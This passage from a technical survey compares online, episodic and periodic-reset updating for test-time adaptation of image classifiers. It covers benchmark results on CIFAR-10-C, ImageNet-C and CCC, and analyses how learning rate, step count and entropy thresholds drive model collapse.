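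The online error of 76.8% can't be the best Tent could achieve, because a learning rate close to zero would have left the source model almost unchanged, with an error of about 70.4%. The grid search evidently didn't include a rate low enough for this network, or didn't select it. A lower rate would have avoided the increase in error and might have brought the error below the source model's.

It is also hard to attribute the reversal to group normalization itself, because the transformers differ from the ResNets in architecture and training as well as in their normalization layers. SAR, which skips inputs with uncertain predictions, still has lower error online (58.0%) than when episodic (69.5%) on the same group-normalized ResNet-50. Online updating can also fail with layer normalization. Conjugate pseudo-labels, a method whose loss is related to entropy, had online errors above 90% on snow,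 frost and elastic distortion with the same ViT-Base.

### A few corruptions drive the averages

The averages combine corruptions on which carrying updates works with others on which the model collapses. This table shows the most extreme corruptions for each network separately. A positive number means that online Tent made more errors than episodic Tent.

| Dataset and network | Exceptional corruptions | Online minus episodic error on these | On the rest |
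|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, group normalization | three kinds of noise, pixelation | +29.1 points | −1.4 points |
| ImageNet-C, group normalization | snow, frost, fog | +20.3 points | +3.6 points |
| ImageNet-C, layer normalization | frost | −1.5 points | −24.3 points |

On CIFAR-10-C, episodic Tent has a lower average error than online Tent only because of four corruptions, the three types of noise and pixelation. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the error was 55.5% with episodic Tent and 86.4% with online Tent. Online Tent did better on nine of the 15 corruptions.

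On this dataset, online Tent raised the error on all five corruptions where the source model was wrong more than 40% of the time, and lowered it on all nine where the source model was wrong less than 26% of the time. We would expect this if entropy minimization works only when most of the confident predictions are right.

The same rule fails on ImageNet-C. With group normalization, the error on frost rose from 57.7% to 81.6%, while the error on contrast, which started higher, fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. With the layer-normalized transformer, the error on snow fell from 84.2% to 52.4%. A user therefore can't judge from the source model's overall error whether it is safe to carry updates. That probably depends on which wrong answers the model gives and how confidently it gives them, but these experiments don't test this.

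The reversal on ImageNet-C is also more widespread. Online Tent was worse on 12 of the 15 corruptions. Snow, frost and fog make up 59% of the net gap, but leaving them out would not change the ranking. Frost was the weak point for the transformer too, but carrying updates lowered its error by at least 17 points on every other corruption.

### Results on networks from 2025 and 2026

Few studies directly compare online and episodic updating on current networks. Recent papers usually carry updates through each corruption and don't report results with a reset after every batch. For example, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Ensemble via Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested only online adaptation. They also excluded networks with batch normalization, which most of the older evidence comes from, because these are sensitive to batch size and unstable during adaptation.

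Zeng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, with a CLIP model that uses layer normalization. Their figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | Without adaptation | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.16% | 61.16% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.78% | 35.79% | 36.98% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.54% | 24.53% | 25.18% |

The episodic runs adapt to single images and the online runs to batches, so the difference between them isn't only the effect of resetting. The average online gains look negligible, at about one point or less, but they hide the same split as in TTAB. On CIFAR-10-C, online Tent lowered accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on the three kinds of noise and glass blur, and raised it by an average of 8.4 points on the other 11 corruptions. Accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 37.94% to 15.42%, while accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 62.41% to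 80.65%. A user who could recognize the bad cases and reset there would benefit substantially from online Tent.

Hwang and colleagues recently tested Tent on the group-normalized ResNet-50, using one image at a time and Tent's published settings. They restored the source model only between corruptions. Kim and colleagues report the unadapted accuracy of what appears to be the same network. The table shows both results, converted to error rates, beside TTAB's figures from 2023.

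| Corruption | TTAB: source | TTAB: online Tent | 2025–26: source | 2025–26: online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 64.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Frost | 57.7% | 81.6% | 52.7% | 79.4% |
| Fog | 66.1% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 98.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 83.9% | 96.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| Contrast | 69.1% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| Pixelation | 65.4% | 54.7% | 71.6% | 50.6% |

The same corruptions cause failures in both experiments, even though the batch sizes and tuning methods differ, so the failures seem to be a stable property of this network and loss rather than an artifact of TTAB's unusual protocol. Transformers also kept their advantage in Hwang and colleagues' tests, where Tent averaged 50.95% accuracy on a ViT-B/16 and 24.11% on the ResNet-50.

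Newer entropy-minimizing methods don't always fail in the same way on the same corruption. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test on the ResNet-50 with 100 random image orders and counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 5%.

| Method | Average accuracy on fog | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5% | 100% |
| DeYO | 21.0% | 66% |
| SaTeen | 23.6% | 62% |
| ReCAP | 39.2% | 33% |
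| SAR | 33.2% | 0% |
| EATA | 46.2% | 0% |

For DeYO, the standard deviation was 25.2 points, larger than the average. Hardly any run is close to that average, because a run tends either to adapt well or to collapse, depending on the order of the images. A paper that reports one run, or even three, could therefore show either a large gain or a collapse for the same method on the same fixed shift.

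The source model's accuracy on fog was 33.6%. Resetting after every image would probably have left accuracy near that level, because plain entropy minimization on a single image rarely changes the predicted label. By that estimate, only EATA and ReCAP gained from carrying updates across the fog images, and ReCAP lost almost all its accuracy in a third of its runs.

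## What carrying updates costs when the stream changes or runs long

A fixed shift is the easiest case for online updating, yet Tent still collapsed on a few corruptions. Deployed models can receive harder streams for three reasons. The shift may change, so that parameters fitted to fog are applied to snow. The stream may run for millions of images, so small errors can grow even without a new shift. The classes may also arrive in clumps, as when a wildlife camera photographs the same herd of deer for an hour.

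Many studies combine two or three problems in one stream, such as a changing shift, errors that build up over time, and examples of the same class arriving together. This makes it hard to tell what a reset would fix. A reset discards parameters that no longer fit after the shift changes, and it also discards accumulated errors. It may do almost nothing when examples of the same class arrive together, because in networks with batch normalization most of the damage can come from the normalization statistics, which Tent recomputes on every batch with or without resets.

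### A stream of constant difficulty

Press and colleagues built the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC) in 2023 to test adaptation on long, changing streams with mixed classes. Corruptions differ greatly in difficulty, so on an ordinary stream a fall in accuracy may only mean that the images got harder. CCC avoids this by keeping the source model's accuracy nearly constant:

1. Corrupt each image twice, with two different corruptions. Each has a severity between 0 and 5, in steps of 0.25.
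2. Measure a source ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination. There are 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 pairs of severities, which makes about 463 million corrupted images.
3. Choose a target accuracy of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard).
4. To move from one corruption to the next, start with the new one at zero. At each step, lower the old severity by 0.25 or raise the new one by 0.25, until the old one reaches zero. Among the possible routes, take the one whose average accuracy is closest to the target.
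5. Show 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 randomly cropped and flipped images at each step. Then pick another corruption and repeat, up to 7.5 million images.

On the medium level, a transition takes about 34 steps, or 68,000 images at 2,000 images per step. At that speed, a stream of about 7.5 million images contains roughly 110 transitions, and an online method with batches of 64 makes about 117,000 updates over the stream. Each level has nine streams, one for each combination of three speeds and three corruption orders.

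The difficulty is constant only for the source model. An adapted model may find some blends of corruptions easier than others, so its accuracy can fluctuate even when adaptation has done no lasting damage.

### Results over 7.5 million images

The older test for changing shifts was concatenated ImageNet-C, which joins the 15 corruptions at the highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. The table compares a ResNet-50's accuracy on the two benchmarks.

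| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium level, Tent's accuracy is 26.5 points below that of recomputed statistics. With Tent's default order, resetting after every batch would have avoided this entire drop. But EATA and RDumb, which keep updates while limiting how far the model can drift, beat recomputed statistics by 7.5 and 11.0 points. On this stream, discarding every update is therefore much better than keeping them all, but clearly worse than keeping updates while limiting drift.

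The shorter benchmark, concatenated ImageNet-C, hid some of these failures. ETA, which lacks EATA's penalty, scores two points higher than EATA there but falls to 1.1% on CCC's medium level. CoTTA also shows no failure on the shorter stream. On a vision transformer, EATA scores 44.4% on that stream against the source model's 40.1%, but on CCC's medium level the same transformer does better without EATA.

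ETA's reversal is most likely due to the length of the stream. According to Press and colleagues, CCC's medium level at 2,000 images per step roughly matches concatenated ImageNet-C in difficulty and rate of change, but is ten times longer. The match isn't perfect, because CCC blends two corruptions and changes them gradually.

Periodic resets don't guarantee higher accuracy than the source model either. Press and colleagues tried RDumb on nine networks, and it beat the source model on all of them at the medium level. At the hard level, it raised one transformer's accuracy from 22.0% to 23.8%, left a second at 22.0%, and lowered a third from 9.3% to 8.0%.

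### How much the speed of change matters

In *RDumb++*, Mishra used medium CCC streams of one million images at all three speeds. Because every stream has the same length, the comparison shows the effect of faster change alone. The last two columns show Mishra's two detectors with full resets.

| Images per step | Source model | RDumb | Reset on entropy jump | Reset on probability jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
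| 1,000 | 15.8% | 37.4% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| 2,000 | 17.2% | 42.7% | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| 5,000 | 17.5% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

RDumb loses 7.3 points between the slowest and the fastest streams, while the entropy trigger loses only 2.1. The source model loses 1.6, so the fastest streams are also slightly harder. Most of RDumb's loss seems to come from the timing of its resets, because the entropy trigger, which resets when the predictions jump, avoids most of it.

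These streams may be too short to show the slow damage that such detectors tend to miss, since even ETA still appeared to work well after 750,000 images of concatenated ImageNet-C.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim et al., 2026) tested ASR on the full-length benchmark by adding its triggered, partial resets to ETA, which lacks protection against drift, and to ROID, which has it.

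| Method | ResNet-50, medium | ResNet-50, hard | Transformer, medium | Transformer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 16.9% | 1.3% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ETA, no resets | 19.0% | 0.3% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| ETA, RDumb's resets | 39.4% | 9.8% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| ETA, ASR | 41.9% | 17.1% | 51.6% | 24.5% |
| ROID, no resets | 40.5% | 12.5% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID, RDumb's resets | 40.1% | 15.4% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
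| ROID, ASR | 42.8% | 22.2% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

For ETA, resetting at all matters far more than the choice of reset method. On the medium level with a ResNet-50, RDumb's schedule adds 20.4 points and ASR adds another 2.5. ROID hardly needs resets at that level, but on the hard level with the transformer its accuracy falls to about that of the source model, and resets nearly double it. ASR's largest advantage is on the hard level with the ResNet-50. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of a held-out hard stream, which may have helped it there.

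REM, an entropy-minimizing method from 2025 that never resets, had the best accuracy on the easier levels. On the transformer, it reached 66.2% on the easy level and 58.0% on the medium level, more than four points above ROID with ASR on both. On the hard level, it averaged 11.0%, below the source model's accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points across streams. REM without resets is the better choice if conditions will stay moderate, but this is hard to know in advance.

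Lim and colleagues' figures for older methods differ from those of Press and colleagues, sometimes by a lot. Lim and colleagues report 19.0% for ETA on the medium level, where Press and colleagues report 1.1%. For EATA on the hard level, they report 0.8% rather than 8.7%. The two groups estimated EATA's penalty differently, but this can't explain the gap for ETA, which has no penalty. Their figures for RDumb agree to within 0.6 points on all three levels. This makes sense if small differences between implementations grow as updates accumulate, because RDumb's reset every 1,000 steps stops that growth.

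### When the same shifts return

We can test the effect of stream length by showing a model the same shifts repeatedly. If its accuracy on fog is lower on the twentieth visit than on the first, the images aren't the cause. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) runs this test with the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, repeated 20 times. Its example of a recurring stream is a surveillance camera that meets the same lighting conditions every day. The full stream has 3 million images for CIFAR-10-C and 1.5 million for ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates on three of the visits.

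| Method | CIFAR-10-C: visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C: visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 54.1% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| ROID | 72.7% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.8% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

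RoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of itself and keeps a small memory balanced across predicted classes. PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' own method, extends RoTTA with limits on drift. Neither relies on plain entropy minimization, so EATA's row is the most relevant to the policies compared here.

The classes in these streams also arrive in clumps, so length isn't the only difficulty. Results from the first visit help separate the two effects. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA and ROID already make far more errors than the source model on the first visit, when errors have had little time to accumulate, so clumped classes are the likely cause. On ImageNet-C, EATA starts 21.6 points better than the source model and ends 17 points worse, so its decline developed over the course of the stream.

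Clumping probably played a smaller part in the ImageNet-C decline. When Lim and colleagues clumped the classes of concatenated ImageNet-C with the same setting, ETA's accuracy stayed at 43.6%. Clumping may still have made errors accumulate faster over a longer stream.

How long a test must run depends on the method. TRIBE, another method in the comparison, had a lower error than PeTTA on every CIFAR-10-C visit and looked stable for 20 visits, but it deteriorated when Hoang and colleagues extended the test to 40. RoTTA still declined when they shuffled the order of the corruptions on every visit.

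In Hoang and colleagues' test, RDumb's error stayed stable but high, near 32% on CIFAR-10-C and 73% on ImageNet-C. However, they used RoTTA as the base method and reset the model after every 1,000 images instead of every 1,000 batches, 64 times as often as Press and colleagues did. Resetting about every 16 batches leaves the model little time to adapt, so these errors may not show how RDumb performs with its original reset interval.

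Repeating the same corruptions doesn't always lower accuracy. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, presumably with mixed classes, and ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the last. On IN-D109, which contains images of 109 classes in several visual styles, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2%. They suggest that predictions become lopsided more easily with fewer classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Tent never collapsed when Press and colleagues ran it for 100 million images on repeated CIFAR-10-C corruptions, which have only ten classes.

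### Collapse without any change in the data

Two small models show how length alone can cause a collapse. Hoang and colleagues used two clusters of points on a line, centered at $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\mu_1 = 2$. The classifier estimates each center from the points it assigns to that class. If a share $\epsilon$ of the points labeled 0 really belong to class 1, each update moves the first center $m$ as follows:

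$$m \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha\,\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\mu_0 + \epsilon\,\mu_1\big]$$

As the center moves toward the other cluster, the boundary between the classes moves too, so more points from class 1 receive the label 0 and $\epsilon$ rises. If $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.1, the center would settle at 0.2 and do little damage. In the simulation, Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels at every step. After 600 updates, the first cluster had spread over all the data. Without the flipped labels, the same classifier stayed accurate.

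The classes were balanced and the data never changed, so the collapse came from a small error that was always in the same direction. If mistakes had been equally common in both directions, the two centers would have moved toward each other by the same amount and the boundary would have stayed in place.

That simulation forces errors on the classifier. The two-layer, entropy-minimizing model of Press and colleagues does not, but its assumptions are strict:

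- There are two equally common classes and only two features. The data are centered, so the model adjusts two scales and no shift.
- One rotation and one dose of noise corrupt the data at the start, and nothing changes afterward.
- Every step uses all 300,000 points at once, for 60,000 steps, so no batch is unrepresentative.
- The rotation turns the data by 20 degrees and the noise by 30. Press and colleagues chose unequal angles because the mismatch is what starts the drift toward the noisy direction.

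Accuracy plateaued when the noise had a variance of 4 in its main direction, but collapsed when the variance was 25 and everything else was the same. Larger batches could not have prevented the collapse, since each step already averaged over the whole dataset.

The model is too simple for estimating how many updates a real network can safely keep, but it does show why no single reset interval suits every stream. On the plateau, a reset only lowers accuracy while the model relearns, but under strong noise the model needs to be reset.

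### Classes that arrive in clumps

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of clumped classes by using clean CIFAR-10 images, which gave the model no image shift to adapt to. They drew the mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where smaller parameters give more uneven mixes. They also ran a temporally correlated version of CIFAR-10-C, in which images of the same class tend to follow one another. The table gives error rates.

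| Stream | Source model | Statistics only | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, parameter 1 | 6.5% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Clean, parameter 0.1 | 5.5% | 64.5% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| Clean, parameter 0.01 | 7.8% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Corrupted, correlated | 44.3% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 79.6% |

Nearly all the damage appears in the statistics-only column, which involves no gradient steps. Episodic and online Tent differ by at most 1.4 points in any row, and both perform far worse than the unadapted model.

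To see why, suppose a channel has a value of about 2 for cats and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. In a batch with ten equally common classes, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so normalization gives a typical cat the value $(2-0.2)/0.61 \approx 3$ and a typical dog about −0.3. In a batch of only cats, the mean is 2, so a typical cat gets 0. A typical dog in a batch of only dogs also gets 0, so the channel no longer separates cats from dogs.

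A reset restores $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to values that suit mixed batches, but $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ still come from the correlated batch. Even with its stopping point chosen using true labels, episodic Tent recovered only 0.7 points on the correlated stream. A better remedy is to use the stored training statistics or a network that normalizes each image separately.

NOTE, a method from 2022, adapts on a memory of recent inputs that it keeps balanced across predicted classes. On the correlated stream, its error was 39.2% when Zhao and colleagues reset it after every batch and 25.7% when they did not. A single batch dominated by a few classes can't supply a balanced memory, so NOTE benefits here from carrying information forward.

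Runs of one class can also spoil the updates themselves, because they can alter the features used to recognize the next class. Resets do help with this. On clean images with the most uneven classes, SHOT's error was 10.1% with resets and 39.1% without.

### What MEMO gains from resets

Episodic MEMO had the lowest error on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, 12.7% against 44.3% for the source model, but this result overstates what MEMO would achieve on one image at a time. In the same benchmark, MEMO's error on the ordinary CIFAR-10-C stream was 38.1%, although the source model's error was identical on both streams. The order of the images can't affect a method that adapts to each image separately, so MEMO's two results should match.

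The difference probably comes from how Zhao and colleagues ran MEMO. To compare all methods fairly, they added up its gradients over a whole batch before updating the model. If almost every image in the batch shows a cat, the combined update pushes every prediction toward "cat", which is usually right. On clean images with the most uneven mix of classes, MEMO's error was just 0.1%, compared with 7.8% for the source model. For a system that receives one image at a time, 38.1% is the better estimate of MEMO's error, which would still be about half of Tent's error on the correlated stream.

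Without resets, MEMO reached 85.2% error on ordinary CIFAR-10-C, so it can fail even when the classes are mixed and the shift stays the same within each corruption. On the much smaller CIFAR-10.1, its error without resets was 14.2%, not far above the source model's 12.8%. The shorter stream and the milder shift could both explain the small gap. Because MEMO changes every weight, these results are weak evidence about the effect of carrying small changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

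### Limiting drift without a reset

In defense of online updating, the worst collapses happened to methods with no limit on drift. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues distinguish two risks of continual updates. The model can forget what the source model knew, and it can accumulate errors from its own wrong predictions. A full reset removes both risks but also discards useful adaptation, which limiting drift is meant to preserve.

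PeTTA makes the limit stronger as the model moves away from the source. For each class $y$, it tracks the average features $m_y$ of the images that the model assigns to that class, and compares them with the average $m_y^0$ and variances $\Sigma_y$ from the source data:

$$D_y = 1 - \exp\!\big(-(m_y - m_y^0)^\top\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(m_y - m_y^0)\big)$$

$D_y$ is zero when the averages match and approaches one as they separate. PeTTA averages $D_y$ over the classes predicted in the batch to get $\bar{D}$. It then sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the source parameters to $\lambda_0\bar{D}$ and the update rate to $\alpha_0(1-\bar{D})$. With Hoang and colleagues' settings of $\lambda_0 = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.001$, $\bar{D} = 0.25$ gives a penalty weight of 2.5 and an update rate of 0.00075. An anchor loss also keeps the model's predicted probabilities close to the source model's.

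Their ablation suggests that it matters what the limit applies to. The table shows average errors over the 20 visits.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no anchor loss | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed penalty on the parameters | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Anchor loss alone | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| Adaptive penalty and update rate | 23.9% | 75.7% |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 60.5% |

A fixed penalty on the parameters barely helped, while keeping the predictions close to the source model's prevented most of the damage. Evidently, a small change in the parameters can change the predictions a great deal, as with the ResNet-50 whose parameters grew visibly only after it had collapsed.

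PeTTA still needs a memory of 64 images, along with feature statistics from the source data that a user may not have. It also slows the drift without undoing it, and Hoang and colleagues say that a collapsed model can recover only through a reset. PeTTA's results have not carried over well to other experiments. Hoang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 36% (64% error) on a CCC stream of medium difficulty, but Lim and colleagues got only 22.6% at the medium level.

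### When memory pays

The case for keeping updates is strongest when shifts return, because what the model learned about fog last week is useful when fog comes back. Lim and colleagues tested this directly with four repeated corruptions, on which the source model's accuracy was 3.1%.

| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 18.8% | 37.2% |
| EATA | 31.3% | 36.4% |
| ROID, no resets | 35.3% | 38.0% |
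| ROID, RDumb's resets | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| ROID, ASR | 35.7% | 43.0% |

With RDumb's resets, ROID was no better on the twentieth visit than on the first. It gained 2.7 points without them and 7.3 with ASR, whose partial resets and penalty preserve some memory of past shifts. With episodic updating, accuracy on a given corruption would be the same on every visit.

The advantage also held on less regular streams. When Lim and colleagues varied the length of each corruption and switched between them more unpredictably, ASR's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 41.3% over 20 transitions, while RDumb's kept dropping after resets.

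On IN-D109, by contrast, 20 visits raised ROID's accuracy by only 0.2 points, with or without ASR. ROID was already well above the source model on the first visit, at 46.0% against 32.5%, and apparently had little left to learn from later visits. RDumb's resets had lowered accuracy by about half a point by the last visit, a small loss for protection against collapse.

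## How learning rate and step count affect each policy

Switching Tent from online to episodic updating without changing the learning rate greatly weakens the adaptation. The learning rate determines how far one gradient step moves the parameters. But predictions depend on how far the parameters are from their source values, which also depends on how many steps the model has taken since its last reset.

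### How far the parameters move

Suppose a method takes $K$ steps per batch at learning rate $r$ and has processed $N$ batches since the last reset. If an affine parameter's gradient $g$ stayed constant, plain gradient descent would move it by

$$|\phi_N - \phi_0| = r \cdot K \cdot N \cdot |g|$$

$N$ is always 1 under episodic updating, never exceeds $T$ under periodic reset, and grows throughout the stream under online updating. The table applies the formula to Tent's ImageNet rate of 0.00025 with one step per batch. The last column adds momentum of 0.9, which *Adapt in the Wild* uses with this rate.

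| Batches since the last reset | Movement, plain steps | Movement, momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 × g | 0.00025 × g |
| 200 | 0.05 × g | 0.48 × g |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × g | 25 × g |

If $g$ is 0.1, for example, one batch changes a scale of 1 by 0.0025%. With momentum, 200 batches change it by about 5%, and 10,000 batches by 250%.

ETA, which uses the same rate, reached its peak accuracy after about 200 steps. With plain gradient steps, an episodic method would need either one step at a learning rate of 0.05 or 200 steps at the original rate on the same batch to move that far. Neither fully replaces 200 different batches, and the single large step also ignores any change in the gradient's direction.

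Momentum widens the gap between the policies. With a momentum of 0.9 and a constant gradient $g$, the velocity builds up from $g$ to $g/(1-0.9) = 10g$, so a long online run moves about ten times as far as it would without momentum. Changing the momentum has no effect on an episodic method that takes one step per batch, because the first step after a full reset has no earlier velocity to add.

The formula works well over short distances. In the worked example with the class boundary, it predicts $\beta = 0.127$ and $\gamma = 1.208$ after ten steps, and the actual values were 0.130 and 1.195. Over thousands of steps it becomes unreliable because the gradient changes. The gradient shrinks as predictions become very confident, and the parts of it specific to each batch partly cancel. If the gradients were purely random, the typical distance would grow with $\sqrt{N}$, and 10,000 batches would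 move a parameter only 100 times as far as one. The effects of a lasting shift, or of a mistake the model keeps making in the same direction, do not cancel in this way.

Adam needs a different calculation because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Its first step after a reset moves almost every parameter by the learning rate $r$, whether the gradient is large or tiny. An episodic method using Adam therefore takes a first step of nearly the same size on a batch that hardly needs adapting as on one that does. Without resets, at Tent's Adam rate of 0.001, a constant gradient of any size would move a parameter by 0.001 after one batch, 0.2 after 200 and 10 after 10,000.

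When Wang and colleagues reduced the batch size for Tent, they reduced the learning rate by the same factor. *Adapt in the Wild* similarly divides its transformer learning rate of 0.001 by 64 when images arrive one at a time. This works for online updating because 64 small steps replace one larger step. Under the same rule, an episodic method that resets after each image would barely adapt, because it takes only one step at a rate of about 0.000016.

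### Taking more steps on each batch

The learning rate and the step count play the same role in the formula, so too much of either should cause the same kind of damage. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* tested this by varying both settings on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Poor combinations lowered Tent's accuracy by up to 59.2 points and SHOT's by up to 64.4. The worst runs were probably close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes.

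Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at SHOT, a related method with a different loss. At a fairly small learning rate, more steps per batch raised its accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but even more steps lowered it to 68.4%. With a single step per batch at a high rate, accuracy also fell as the stream went on. They attribute both declines to too much adaptation on earlier batches.

The choice of images for the extra steps also matters. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) proposes a method that takes extra steps on recent batches instead of repeating the current one. On ImageNet-C, its error kept falling with more of these steps, though more slowly beyond two. The method also merges the current model with saved earlier versions, which may have limited the damage from extra steps.

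Episodic updating can also adapt a model too much, but the damage cannot build up across batches. Wu and colleagues tested one, three and five steps on their speech model, resetting it after every five recordings. The table gives word error rates under background noise, all at a learning rate of 0.0001.

| Loss | No steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, all word fragments | 5.83% | 5.47% | 5.23% | 5.49% |
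| Entropy, confident fragments only | 5.83% | 5.54% | 5.23% | 4.99% |
| Predictions as labels, confident fragments only | 5.83% | 5.61% | 5.87% | 5.16% |

In the last two rows, the loss uses only fragments on which the model's confidence is at least 0.8. Error was still falling at five steps with this filter, whereas without it five steps were worse than three, though still better than none. But the error in the last row fluctuates by more than the 0.26-point increase in the first row, so that increase may be noise. Translation into English was also still improving at five steps without a filter, so the best step count seems to depend on the task.

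Maharana and colleagues note that continual adaptation methods are often limited to one forward and one backward pass per batch. This limit suits online updating, which can spread many small steps over the stream, but an episodic method can then increase only its learning rate, not its step count.

### Why the best choice for one batch can harm the next

These problems persisted in online runs even when Zhao and colleagues used the labels to choose the best number of steps for each batch. The runs soon lost their early gains, with SHOT at every learning rate they tried and also with Tent and NOTE.

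Let $k_t$ be the number of steps on batch $t$, and $a_t$ the resulting accuracy. The total accuracy over a stream is

$$\text{online: } \sum_t a_t(k_1, k_2, \ldots, k_t), \qquad \text{episodic: } \sum_t a_t(k_t)$$

In the episodic sum, each choice affects only one term, so it cannot harm later batches. In the online sum, $k_1$ affects every term.

Suppose 20 steps on the first batch give 72% accuracy and one step gives 70%. Suppose also that the best possible accuracy on the second batch is 64% when starting from the 20-step parameters and 71% when starting from the one-step parameters. Taking 20 steps on the first batch then gives a best possible average of 68%, while taking one step gives 70.5%. If the model is reset between batches, the second batch starts from the source model in either case, so taking 20 steps on the first batch doesn't lower accuracy on the second.

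Labels help less than we might expect because they only determine when to stop. The unlabeled loss still sets the direction of every step, so its errors still affect the updates. Choosing zero steps doesn't undo earlier damage, because it keeps the parameters from the previous batch.

A few greedy choices of step count could move the parameters to the limit of the safe range. Zhao and colleagues' online test of Tent used a learning rate of 0.005 and probably the same limit of 50 steps per batch as their other small-image tests. If using the labels to choose the step count led to all 50 steps each time, ten batches would move the parameters by $0.005 \times 50 \times 10 = 2.5$ times the gradient. Without momentum, Tent's ImageNet settings take 10,000 batches to move that far. This comparison is rough because the networks and gradients differ.

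Zhao and colleagues also tried EATA's penalty and CoTTA's random restoration of weights. Both somewhat reduced the dependence on earlier batches, but results still varied widely with the learning rate and the number of steps. Each method also adds its own settings.

### The entropy threshold as a hidden learning rate

Press and colleagues tested how sensitive RDumb and EATA are to the entropy threshold $H_0$, above which both methods ignore a prediction. The default is $0.4 \ln 1000$. The table gives average accuracy over the three difficulty levels of CCC.

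| Threshold, as a multiple of ln 1000 | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.8% | 31.6% |
| 0.2 | 27.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.3 | 29.9% | 33.1% |
| 0.4 | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 28.7% | 30.7% |
| 0.6 | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.33% | 16.8% |

Press and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that RDumb is less sensitive than EATA and better at every threshold. At 0.6, EATA is 2.3 points better, and between 0.1 and 0.6 its accuracy varies by only 3.0 points, compared with 7.4 for RDumb. RDumb's advantage in robustness comes from the highest threshold, where EATA falls almost to chance. RDumb's accuracy there is still slightly below the source model's average of 17.6% and well below the 25.8% from recomputing statistics alone.

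Raising the threshold $H_0$ lets in more uncertain images and also gives more weight to the images already accepted. The loss multiplies each accepted image's entropy by $e^{H_0 - H}$, so raising $H_0$ from $0.4 \ln 1000$ to $0.7 \ln 1000$ multiplies those weights by $1000^{0.3} \approx 7.9$. With plain gradient descent or momentum, this has the same effect as raising the learning rate for those images almost eightfold.

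This probably explains part of EATA's collapse. Its penalty for moving away from the source model does not grow with the threshold, so the entropy loss outweighs it. RDumb still limits the damage by resetting every 1,000 steps, but the parameters can now move much further between resets, so a shorter interval might suit the higher threshold better. This explanation depends on the optimizer, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. Press and colleagues mention Adam when defining RDumb, but list gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00025 in their experimental settings.

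RDumb's default settings transferred fairly well between networks. At CCC's medium level, it beat EATA on seven of nine networks by an average of 4.5 points and lost on the other two by an average of 0.25 points. At the hard level, EATA was better on four of the nine.

### Learning rates that change during the stream

A method can also change its learning rate during adaptation. *PALM* (2024) uses gradient size to choose which layers to update, then adjusts the learning rates of the parameters in those layers according to their sensitivity to the shift. It reports better results than earlier methods on several standard benchmarks for continual adaptation. These results reflect both the choice of layers and the adjusted rates, so they are limited evidence for adjusting the rate alone.

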